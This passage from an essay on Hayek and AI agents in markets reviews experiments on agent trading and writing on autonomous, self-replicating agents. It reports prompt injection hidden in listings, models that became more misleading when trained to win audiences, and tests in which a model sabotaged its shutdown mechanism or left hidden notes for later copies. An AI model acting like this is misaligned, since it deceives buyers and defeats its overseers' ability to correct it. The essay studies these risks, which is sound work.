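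In a later article, Vanberg tries to make Hayek's position consistent. He finds both a "rational liberal" and an "evolutionary agnostic" in Hayek's writing. The rational liberal wanted to improve institutions and thought that markets work beneficially only if laws have the right content. The evolutionary agnostic held that whatever increased human numbers has governed history, whether we like it or not. Vanberg thinks the two views are compatible if human purposes play a part in the evolutionary process, and he points to what Darwin wrote about breeders. A breeder can't create the variations among her dogs, but she can choose which dogs to breed from, so the breed comes to suit her wishes.

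Similarly, a legislature can't invent the next useful AI service, but it can change the law so that companies no longer profit from hiding the cancellation page and still profit from solving customers' problems. Competition keeps producing new variants, and people judge the rules that decide which ones spread. A law chosen this way still has to work in practice, and it fails if everybody evades it.

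This is the most convincing version of Hayek's theory, but it weakens the accelerationists' case because it no longer treats the fact that a rule evolved as proof that the rule serves people. They can still argue from the knowledge problem, since legislators can be wrong about what a rule will do.

### Orders that conflict

diZerega counts democracy as a spontaneous order alongside the market and science, whereas Hayekians often treat legislation as the opposite of spontaneous order. He uses the term more narrowly than most people. For him, a spontaneous order lets anyone take part on equal terms under the same explicit procedures, and it produces a simple signal that shows people whether their plans are working. Markets have prices, democracies have votes, and science has tests such as measurement and experiment. Language and culture don't qualify because they have no such signal, and the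 common law doesn't because only judges take part in developing it.

He also argues that every such order favours certain values, whatever its participants want. His best example is Working Assets, an investment company that chose its investments partly on social grounds. A banker told the owners that selling shares to the public would by itself raise the value of their stock by 30 percent. They refused because they expected stock-market investors to push their other aims aside.

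These biases bring the orders into conflict. Scientists want as many people as possible to read their articles, while publishers want only readers who pay. When private equity firms buy hospital emergency rooms, profit counts for more and doctors' judgement for less. When the United States abolished slavery, a political decision wiped out an enormous amount of market wealth.

If diZerega is right, a legislature can restrict AI companies without attacking spontaneous order, because the law may be a case of one spontaneous order setting the terms on which another operates. The law could still be a bad one. Voters express a view on dozens of issues with a single vote, so legislators learn much less from it about a particular AI rule than a manager learns about tin from its price. diZerega also notes that successful organizations try to get the rules changed in their favour. He cites the American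 businessman Samuel Insull, who sought federal regulation of his own industry because he preferred it to dealing with each state separately.

His analysis becomes more worrying where software replaces the people in a market. He cites landlords who let algorithms set rents and hedge funds that hand management tasks to computer programs, and he expects that software will soon make important investment decisions without any human input. The owners of Working Assets could turn down the 30 percent because they cared about other things. An AI agent told to maximize the stock's value would have accepted. Its principals could have told it about their other aims, but only if they had thought of them in advance, whereas people usually consider such aims when they make a decision without having to list them.

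### Rules without a history

People have lived under rules of property and contract for centuries, and they suffered the consequences themselves when a rule was bad. AI agents that bargain with one another, check one another's claims or settle disputes have no comparable history. The measure of a rule's success may also change. In Hayek's theory, a rule that starved people would tend to shrink the group that followed it, which gave people some crude protection. But if developers copy whatever rules the highest-earning agents use, a rule can spread even if it supports no additional people.

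An accelerationist can answer that a new AI restriction has no history either, and that its drafters are doing what Hayek warned against by reasoning out a rule whose effects they can't foresee. And in Hayek's account, progress came from people who broke the rules. A cautious authority might well have stopped the first lenders who charged interest. This is a good reason to be careful with restrictions, especially a scheme that would replace property and contract throughout the industry, such as a ministry that allocates every AI chip.

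But new agents can make inherited rules fail even if nobody changes the rules. Suppose a small-claims court can hear 200 cases a week. It copes because filing a claim takes a person an evening, so few people file without a serious grievance. If AI agents can file 100,000 claims overnight, the court stops working, because its rules relied on an unwritten limit, the human effort of filing. Hayek wanted people to respect traditions because no one fully understands what makes them work. For the same reason, no one can be confident that they will keep working among participants who don't get tired, can't go to prison and can be copied.

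Hayek's second argument therefore recommends caution about both new restrictions and new agents, and more caution the further they depart from what people have already tried. Making some person or company responsible for every contract an agent signs would be a small change, since employers are already responsible for much of what their employees do. Letting agents own property and sign contracts for themselves would be a much larger change, since the long record of markets comes from markets among people.

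In Hayek's theory, groups could learn from one another only because they lived under different rules. If one country lets AI agents hire staff and sign leases while its neighbour requires a person's approval, both will know more in five years from comparing the results. They couldn't make that comparison if companies released the same agents everywhere in the same month, or if a single restriction applied worldwide. So a Hayekian has reason to prefer different rules in different countries, as long as the harm from a bad rule stays in the country that adopted it.

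## What has been observed when AI agents trade and compete

Researchers have only recently begun to observe AI agents buying, selling and setting prices. The experiments are small, and most used models that developers have since improved on. Still, these experiments are the most direct evidence so far on whether markets continue to lead to discoveries when AI agents do the trading.

### How agents could make markets work better

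The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the cost of using markets strongly affects how people organize production. Somebody has to find prices, negotiate terms, write the contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents could do this work very cheaply. A person with a leaking sink might phone two plumbers, but an agent could ask forty for a quote, book the best one and follow up until the job is done.

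Cheaper trade would also put more scattered knowledge to use. Hayek's machine stands idle part of the week. If a day's rental would bring in $80 but finding a customer takes $100 worth of somebody's time, the owner leaves the machine idle, and no price reflects that it is available. If an agent can find the customer for $1, the owner rents it out.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be patient bargainers, since their time costs little. An agent could start negotiating next summer's holiday rental in January and keep many conversations going at once. They also expect agents to resist sales tactics that exploit people's mistakes, such as selling phone contracts that match few customers' usage. Companies would then earn more by improving their products and less by confusing their customers.

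Agents could also convey people's wishes in far more detail than prices do. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a method for matching, for example, nurses with hospitals. Each nurse applies to her first choice, each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for, and the rejected nurses apply to their next choice, until no rejected nurse has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no nurse and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. But everyone has to rank all the options, which few people would do for a thousand jobs. Shahidi and colleagues think an agent could work out the ranking from a description in plain language. It might also notice wishes its principal has never put into words. If a home buyer keeps returning to houses with large windows near parks, her agent could ask whether she cares about daylight and green space.

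AI agents may not benefit everyone. One applicant benefits from having an agent write 500 tailored job applications, but if everybody does it, employers have trouble picking the right candidate. Sellers may find new ways to hide the true price. A shopping platform's agent may steer customers towards what the platform wants to sell.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) also warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that principals can make their agents as stubborn as they like when bargaining. If a buyer would pay up to $100 for a bicycle and the seller would accept $60, a sale creates a gain of $40 for them to share. But if each tells an agent to refuse any deal that brings less than $25 of that, there is no sale. They also describe a theoretical model by the economist Annie Liang, in which AI stand-ins search an unlimited pool of other people's stand-ins for a good match. When enough traits matter, small errors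 in how the stand-ins represent people cancel the benefit of the search, and a person does better by meeting just two others face to face.

### The Austrian objection

Some followers of Hayek expect trade between AI agents to worsen price discovery rather than bring a Coasean improvement. *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies*, an essay in the free-market Mises Institute's Mises Wire, argues that two agents can only work out what their instructions already imply. The buyer's agent has a budget and quality requirements, the seller's agent has a profit margin and a capacity, and they settle on a price that satisfies both. The essay contrasts this with a woman who pays $12 because she can't be bothered to walk to another shop, which reveals something about her that no program could have extracted beforehand. It adds that nobody can program the entrepreneurial alertness Kirzner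 described, and concludes that an economy of agents would resemble central planning, because people set the agents' objectives just as planners set production targets.

The comparison with planning is the weakest part. A planner sets targets for everyone, whereas thousands of principals would each set their own agents' objectives using what they know.

People can also learn something new from a market even if its result was already implicit in what they wanted. In the tin example, the new price was implicit in the five firms' values and the 80 tons of supply, but nobody knew it because nobody knew all five values. Five agents bidding with fixed limits would have raised the price to the same range and priced out the same toy maker. Conveying such scattered information is most of what Hayek credited prices with in 1945.

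The objection is stronger against the cannery's lacquer. An agent told to buy tin for at most $30 a ton has no reason to look for a substitute, but it might find one if told to line the cans as cheaply as possible. So how much agents discover depends partly on how broadly people define their tasks, and the essay assumes that people will define them narrowly.

Anthropic's Project Deal experiment shows how agents can bring the knowledge of the people they represent into a market. According to Anthropic, its Claude model first interviewed participants about what they wanted to sell, their asking prices and how they liked to negotiate. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings and haggled with one another in Slack, a workplace chat program, and the participants later met to exchange the goods. The news site ForkLog reports 186 deals, worth a little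 over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listings. It adds that participants were broadly satisfied and that some would pay for such a service.

The kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind includes knowing that a colleague no longer wants an item and would sell it for $20. But the agents could use only what people thought to mention in an interview. Someone browsing in person may realize she wants something only when she sees it, and her agent would have missed it.

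The essay's argument about scores is better. If a purchasing agent ranks suppliers by a formula, suppliers gain more from improving their score than from improving their work. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The essay says that human buyers eventually notice and change the formula, while an agent with a fixed objective does not.

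Its evidence is online advertising, where programs have traded with each other for over a decade. It cites one estimate that fraud costs advertisers $41.4 billion a year and another that fraud takes 20 to 30 percent of all spending. But it also calls this a trillion-dollar market, and $41.4 billion would be only about 4 percent of that, so the true scale of the fraud is unclear. Still, fake clicks from automated programs show that agents can trade actively for years in something worthless to the people paying for it.

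### Matching buyers with sellers

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, built a larger, entirely artificial market in *Magentic Marketplace*. Each customer's agent received a request, such as crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent searched for restaurants, questioned their agents, received offers and paid for one. The restaurants' agents knew their own menus but not the customer's budget. The larger version of this market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers repeated the experiments with contractors in place of restaurants.

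They scored each purchase as

Benefit to the customer = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the customer gets everything she asked for and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who gets them for $10 at a place with music and outdoor seating gains $12. If the place has no music, she loses the $10 she paid.

When the agents searched for themselves, the models from the large AI companies beat the simple rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When they were given the three best matches instead, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. By asking questions, the agents learned things the listings left out, such as whether a restaurant had parking or live music.

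This result supports the Coasean case and is the kind one would expect from Hayek's 1945 essay. It isn't evidence about discovery in the sense of his 1968 lecture. The researchers could calculate the best possible total only because they had written all the menus. No restaurant invented a dish during the experiment, and no agent learned from one order to the next.

The agents also did worse when they had more options. In the larger restaurant market, when the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but that didn't improve its results.

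Bansal and colleagues think one cause is that every model tended to take the first offer that arrived. First offers won between 60 and 100 percent of the time, and third offers hardly ever won. The tendency was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where first offers won 60 percent of the time and third offers 13 percent. This does no harm when all the offers are equally good. But if a restaurant that charges $12 and replies in one second regularly beats one that charges $9 and replies in five, customers' choices will carry little information about what they want, and owners will spend their money on faster software instead of better or cheaper food.

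The researchers also had some businesses cheat by claiming fake awards, inventing reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hiding text in a listing that posed as an instruction to the agent reading it, which is called prompt injection. These tactics hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but the strongest injection worked on it about half the time in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, the cheating business often received every payment when it used prompt injection.

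Newer models may resist such tricks better, since the stronger ones already did. But a more capable model isn't better at everything a buyer needs. Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to deceive, yet it was also one of the two that took the first offer every time in some conditions.

Better models might not solve another problem seen in Project Deal, where participants with weaker agents got worse deals. ForkLog reports that Anthropic ran four versions of the market, only one of which determined who actually got what. In two versions every participant's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two Anthropic randomly gave some participants the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item on average and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. These gaps were more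 than a tenth of the average deal's value of about $22, but the 69 participants did not clearly notice them.

The participants were colleagues trading small items in a pilot study, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other markets. But if people can't tell that their agent bargains badly, they won't switch to a better one, and competition among the companies that sell agents will do little to remove the bad ones. Market success serves people only if buyers can judge what they get, and here they would have to judge the agent itself.

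### An agent that runs a shop

A market that lasts for only one round of trading can't show the effects of losses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop that an agent named Claudius has run in the company's San Francisco lunchroom, with help from Andon Labs. Claudius finds suppliers, sets prices and takes orders from staff, while people stack the shelves. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, and employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

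The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 the project had led to AI-run stores and cafes.

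The shop's agents did make some modest discoveries that went beyond working out what fixed instructions implied. The most popular custom product was a stress ball with the company's logo. One agent, which handled custom merchandise, even found a way to profit from some tungsten cubes, which became easier once Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them in-house. But all the customers were people, and their requests supplied many of the ideas. The shop therefore doesn't test the Austrian objection where it is strongest, in a market where both the buyers and the sellers are agents.

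Losses also worked differently than Hayek described. A shopkeeper with her own money at stake would have had to change or close, but Anthropic could afford to cover Claudius's losses while it studied them and changed the model, its tools and its instructions. The company credits much of the improvement to forcing Claudius to follow procedures.

Claudius remained easy to fool. An employee offered it a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and it was ready to go ahead until a second employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes come from training models to be helpful, which makes them act more like a friend than a merchant.

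### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Competition can weaken even when nobody is deceived. In experiments that Hadfield and Koh survey, independent pricing programs that met repeatedly in simulated markets came to charge more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to cooperate. Other researchers got similar results with language models, and there is also evidence from German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017.

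A made-up example shows how this might happen. Two shops sell the same battery, which costs them $6. Each day 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. When both shops charge $10, each makes $200 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $9 makes $300 that day. But if the rival's program responds by charging $7 and both shops stay at that price, each makes only $50 a day from then on. A program that tracks its own profit will learn to leave the price at $10, without the shops exchanging promises or messages.

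Programs may also end up with prices above the competitive level by mistake. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Abada and Lambin, who suggest that pricing programs stop experimenting too early. When researchers force the programs to keep trying other prices, prices move back towards the competitive level. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a related problem in simulated financial trading. A program trades aggressively, loses money because of random noise, and then avoids trading that way. Once this has happened to all the programs, none tries it again, so none learns that aggressive trading would have been profitable.

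This result complicates the case for relying on competition to discover things. The programs compete and learn from profit and loss, as the theory requires, yet they settle on a false belief and stop testing it. The competitors in these simulations ended exploration themselves, without the central authority that Verdon feared would end it, and an outside requirement to keep experimenting helped restore it.

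Human sellers can also keep prices high without communicating with one another. But competition law relies mainly on evidence of explicit communication, and programs that learn separately leave none. The Mises Wire essay therefore calls for antitrust rules that also cover coordination without an agreement, even though it is skeptical of planning.

### Winning by misleading people

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens to AI models that developers train to win customers, votes or attention. (Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, has become a nickname for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value.) Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote pairs of sales pitches for real electronics products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an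 audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each picked the message they preferred.

The researchers then trained each model to write more like the messages that won a majority. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, a separate model checked the new messages for false or harmful content, and people confirmed that its judgements were accurate. The table gives the results for the version with comments. An untrained model would win half its contests against itself, so a win rate above 50 percent is an improvement.

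| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the death toll in a post about a bombing from at least 78 to 80. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

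Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases but remained a small minority. El and Zou make the trade-off look neater than it is. Their abstract pairs a 6.3 percent rise in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. In the last row of the table, Llama attracted more attention while spreading less disinformation. And when Qwen learned only from the winning sales pitches, its rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half while its sales hardly changed.

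The Price equation separates two possible causes of these exceptions. Selection makes misleading pitches more common if they win more often, but training also copies winners inexactly and can introduce faults of its own. Qwen had so little success in sales that selection for winning pitches can hardly explain its extra false claims there. A more direct test would compare how often honest and misleading pitches for the same product win.

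The simulated customers also had no way to check a claim. They never received the watch case, returned it or warned anyone else. So the experiment shows what competition rewards when customers judge sellers only by their words, which is fairly realistic for a social media post but less so for a shop that depends on repeat customers. The gains do carry over to people to some extent: when El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to human participants, the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent.

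### Old failures and the effect of copying

Most of these failures also occur in human markets, where people settle for an early offer, are overwhelmed by too many options, and exaggerate what they are selling. That is why countries have laws such as the American ban on deceptive trade practices, on which El and Zou based their check on sales pitches. Prompt injection is new because it exploits the way a model can mistake text it is reading for an instruction. AI agents also differ from people in that thousands of them may be near copies of one another, so an ordinary mistake can move the whole market.

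Hadfield and Koh explain when the mistakes of shopping agents would leave prices intact. Each buyer must be too small to affect the price alone, and the agents' errors must be independent and average out to zero. If each of *n* agents typically misjudges a product's value by *s* dollars, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is *r*, then

Typical error of the average = *s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

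If 10,000 agents are each typically wrong by $2 and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about 2 cents. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average is typically wrong by $1. If they all make the same error, the average is wrong by $2, and adding more agents doesn't help. People also copy one another's mistakes, as the tin dealers did when they mistook a rising price for inside information. But people differ in experience and temperament, and some usually disagree with the crowd.

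Copying may also make fraud easier, because a hidden instruction that works on one copy of a shopping agent is likely to work on the others, whereas someone who cheats human shoppers has to find a story that works on each of them. Copying might also help agents keep prices high. Hadfield and Koh note that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even if they meet only once, which people can't do in the same way. In the battery example, each shop could use a program that charges $10 if the other shop's program is identical and $7 if it isn't. If one owner switched programs to undercut the other, the other shop's program would drop its price to $7.

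Project Vend offers a small example of copies of a model failing to correct each other. Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, to stop it from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents exchanged ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of discussing the business. Anthropic points out that they ran on the same underlying model and so shared many blind spots. Cash therefore provided less of a second opinion than a human manager usually would.

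*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show why the same thing matters for skill. In its example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse scores. A team's rating is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which heavily penalizes a low score in either one. Alone, the coder and the writer each rate 1.8. Together they average 5 in both skills and rate 5. A hypothetical AI system that scores 6 at coding and 3 at writing rates 4, which is better than either person alone but worse than the two together. A thousand copies of it also rate 4, because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses. A company could avoid this by combining different AI systems, so the example is an argument against relying on one system, not against using AI.

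Some writers count copying among AI agents' greatest strengths. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025), in *Beyond the Sum*, expect agents to pass on everything they learn without loss, so that knowledge no longer stays in one place. This would spread discoveries faster than word of mouth, but somebody has to make them first, and Hayek expected discoveries to come from people who know different things and try different things. A thousand copies of an agent, each with a different principal, could still have that variety if each uses what its own principal knows. If they rely mostly on their shared training, they will tend to look for discoveries in the same places.

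Using agents from several developers should help against a trick that works on only one model. It would have done less to counter the tendency to take the first offer, which Bansal and colleagues found in every model they tested, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

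## AI agents that own resources and copy themselves

In Project Deal and Project Vend, people supplied the money and owned whatever the agents earned. The comparison between AI agents and human traders is weakest when an agent keeps its earnings, reinvests them and pays for its own copies. Such an agent is autonomous in the sense that it keeps and spends resources without a person deciding each use.

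### Whose aims the market serves

Suppose two copies of a translation program each make a profit of $100,000 a year. A retired teacher owns one copy and spends the profit on travel, dentistry and her grandchildren. The other copy owns itself and spends its profit on renting servers to run more copies. Customers benefit equally from both, but the teacher's money pays people to improve her life, while the self-owned program's money goes to whoever can supply more computing power.

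Hayek had people in mind when he wrote about the participants in a catallaxy. If autonomous agents take part, prices will direct resources towards whatever the agents spend on, in proportion to what they can pay. When an agent outbids a clinic for electricity, the clinic has to cut back, just as the toy maker had to give up its tin. The price system would be working as Hayek described, and the agents might discover a great deal by trading, but the market would serve people less. Trade would still reward mutual benefit, as Miller and Drexler argue, but some of the beneficiaries would be programs.

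The agents' aims may matter too, if their lives can go well or badly. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain". But an agent spreads by earning and reinvesting, whether or not it enjoys anything, so its success would not be evidence that its life was going well.

Some cases fall in between, such as a person who legally owns an agent but never looks at its accounts. The agent still works for her if she can withdraw the money or stop the agent whenever she likes, but her ownership means much less if she no longer understands what it does with the money.

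### What agents can own and do in 2026

American states have started to rule out the legal personhood that would let AI systems hold property in their own name. According to The Regulatory Review, Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts four states that have passed these bills and eight more that have considered them. The most detailed is a Missouri bill that would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts, and from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, according to the Missouri House of Representatives summary.

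Where no such law applies, an agent can act through a company. The blog Rentier Digital describes an agent called Manfred that operates through a limited liability company with a bank account. A person named Conder signed as guarantor and is liable if the company breaks a contract or harms someone. This is one blog's account of one case, but it shows that the law may require a person to accept liability without requiring a person to make the decisions. Cryptocurrency requires even less, because a program that holds the key to a digital wallet can spend from it without a bank checking its identity.

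AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues for keeping open the question of whether AI can have legal personhood. Corporations aren't conscious either, yet they own property and pay fines. An agent with its own goals might also behave better if a court could punish it. However, a fine deters an agent only if it has something to lose, so this proposal involves letting agents accumulate wealth.

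An agent that is allowed to hold money may still be unable to earn it or copy itself. In *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on the abilities they would need to copy themselves without help. The best model did well on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but the researchers concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating itself. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that two newer models had succeeded in more than 60 percent of its replication tests. It had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, and thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results probably understate what agents can do now. Claudius still depended on people to earn money, even in its profitable weeks.

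### Who ends up with the wealth

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies which consumers survive in an economy with complete markets, where people can insure against or bet on every possible event. A consumer fails to survive, in the paper's sense, if the share of the economy's output they consume shrinks towards zero. The paper proves that survival depends only on how accurate the consumer's beliefs are and on their discount factor, which is how much weight they give to future consumption compared with present consumption.

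A betting game shows how the two work together. A coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. In each round, an agent and a person each spend some of their wealth and bet the rest on the next toss, dividing it between heads and tails in proportion to how likely they think each is. The agent knows the true odds, and the person believes they are even. After heads, the agent's wealth relative to the person's grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After tails, it shrinks by a factor of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After a typical ten tosses, six heads and four tails, the agent's wealth relative to the person's has grown by 22 percent.

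Saving can reverse this. If the person keeps 99 percent of her wealth in each round and the agent keeps 96 percent, the agent loses about 10 percent on her over the same ten tosses, despite predicting better. In general,

Average growth of the agent's relative wealth = ln(share the agent keeps / share the person keeps) + (person's error − agent's error)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a trader's error is the average of ln(true probability / believed probability). The agent's error is zero in this game and the person's is about 0.02.

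An AI agent may forecast better than most people, and it can reinvest nearly everything it earns because it doesn't need to eat, raise children or retire. It could have both advantages without improving anyone's life.

The outcome could even be Pareto optimal, the economist's usual standard of efficiency, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Blume and Easley's result holds for Pareto optimal allocations, which can still leave some members of an economy with almost nothing. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a different standard for ranking financial markets in which people hold conflicting beliefs. By that standard, restrictions such as borrowing limits can be warranted.

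The theory doesn't prove that agents would take over. Blume and Easley also show that their result can fail when markets are incomplete, as real markets are. Few people, for example, can buy insurance against their profession disappearing. In such markets, traits other than accuracy can matter for survival, and the more accurate trader may not win. In a later paper, they add that even with complete markets, a trader can meet the known conditions for survival and still vanish.

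Much depends on who owns the agents, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose autonomous agents hold $1 of the world's $100 in wealth, and their wealth grows by 10 percent a year while people's grows by 2 percent.

| Year | Agents' share if they keep their earnings | People's wealth if agents keep their earnings | People's wealth if people own the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $99 | $100 |
| 30 | 9% | $179 | $197 |
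| 61 | 50% | $331 | $666 |
| 90 | 90% | $588 | $5,901 |

The ratio of the agents' wealth to people's grows by a factor of 1.10/1.02 each year, so it rises from 1:99 to 1:1 in about 61 years. If people own the agents, people keep all the wealth and the faster growth makes them richer, though perhaps only a few of them. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* argues that how robots affect workers depends mainly on who owns the robots, and recommends that workers own part of the machines that replace them.

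The example assumes that both growth rates stay constant for decades, that nobody taxes the agents or seizes their assets, and that people can't earn the agents' return by investing in the same things. The agents' 10 percent growth rate is the most doubtful assumption, because rival agents would bid up the price of chips and electricity, reducing one another's profits. If the agents' wealth grew by only 3 percent a year, they would need about 470 years to reach half of all wealth. If people also earn 10 percent but their wealth grows by only 2 percent because they spend the rest on living well, their share falls partly because of that spending. In the table, people are almost six times richer by year 90, even though their share of wealth has fallen to a tenth.

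### Owners who can't see what their machines do

Legal ownership may not be enough. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own every firm and all the electricity. Firms use machines, and the AI in each machine determines how much of the machine's output goes into building new machines and how much into goods for people. Each new machine inherits the AI of the machine that built it, with occasional small errors.

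If buyers can tell exactly how each AI behaves, a machine that builds too many machines sells for less, so firms use fewer of that kind and it dies out. But if buyers see only an imperfect signal of performance, the only stable outcome is that machines build nothing but machines and people consume nothing.

Small faults can spread because they are disproportionately hard to detect. Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine diverts some share of its output from people's goods to new machines. Its advantage in spreading equals that share, and the penalty that buyers impose equals five times the square of the share. A machine that diverts 40 percent gains 40 points and loses 80, so it dies out, but one that diverts 10 percent gains 10 and loses 5, so it spreads. Once such machines are normal, slightly worse ones can spread in the same way. Better monitoring raises the penalty, but the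 advantage is still larger for a small enough fault.

The model describes where the economy would end up but not how long it would take to get there. It also leaves out anyone who would notice the shops emptying and respond. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests two changes to the model. One is to have costs rise with scale, which would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. The other is to give people a wider choice of contracts with the machines, so that an owner might, for example, pay for a machine only once it had delivered its goods. Both changes are sensible, but they work by helping owners see or limit what the machines do, and ownership protects people only as far as they can tell where the output goes.

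### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Ely and Szentes start with machines that err slightly. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will produce harmful agents even if most developers try to build good ones:

1. Natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and variants that spread at different rates. AI agents will meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different uses, build new versions from old ones and copy what works.
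2. Competition among companies and among armies pushes people to give agents more authority and check them less. Those who refuse fall behind.
3. Being useful helps an agent spread, but so does merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, or gathering resources. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law".
4. In nature, animals mostly help relatives or those who can return the favour. People would be neither to agents that no longer needed them.
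5. So the most influential agents will probably be selfish. AI generations could pass in minutes, which would leave people little time to respond.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An AI that takes over someone's job often qualifies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AIs that help people develop smarter AIs whose workings are harder to interpret. Selfish AI in this broad sense already exists, but a program can replace a typist without resisting its own removal. Step 5 is alarming only if selection also produces agents that hide their behaviour, resist shutdown and take resources.

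Hadfield and Koh cite tests that showed some signs of such behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and a Claude model that expected to lose its memory tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. These tests show that today's training can produce the traits Hendrycks fears, but not that agents with those traits spread faster, which his argument depends on.

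### People as breeders

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Like Vanberg, they point to dog breeders, who have made many dogs meek and obedient. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not come about because GPT-4 copied itself in the wild and competed with other models.

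Hendrycks expects commercial pressure to override the breeders' judgement. He cites as evidence the move from programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could inspect, to neural networks that even their makers don't fully understand. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite fierce competition. Passengers care about safety, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Regulation and liability laws also helped, but Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate because it can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor.

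The breeding reply works only if people control copying, notice harmful traits, and want to get rid of them, and none of this is guaranteed. Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army may want aggressive AI, so Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Users' approval has already selected for flattery in chatbots. Harmful traits can also be hard to notice. Potato growers, who knew nothing about genes, sometimes ended up with poisonous varieties.

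An agent that understood what its testers were looking for might also hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish agent would do this, so deception can't explain how selfishness began. Their objection to Hendrycks's evolutionary account is fair, but training could produce a selfish agent by accident, and that agent would be just as dangerous as one that evolved to be selfish.

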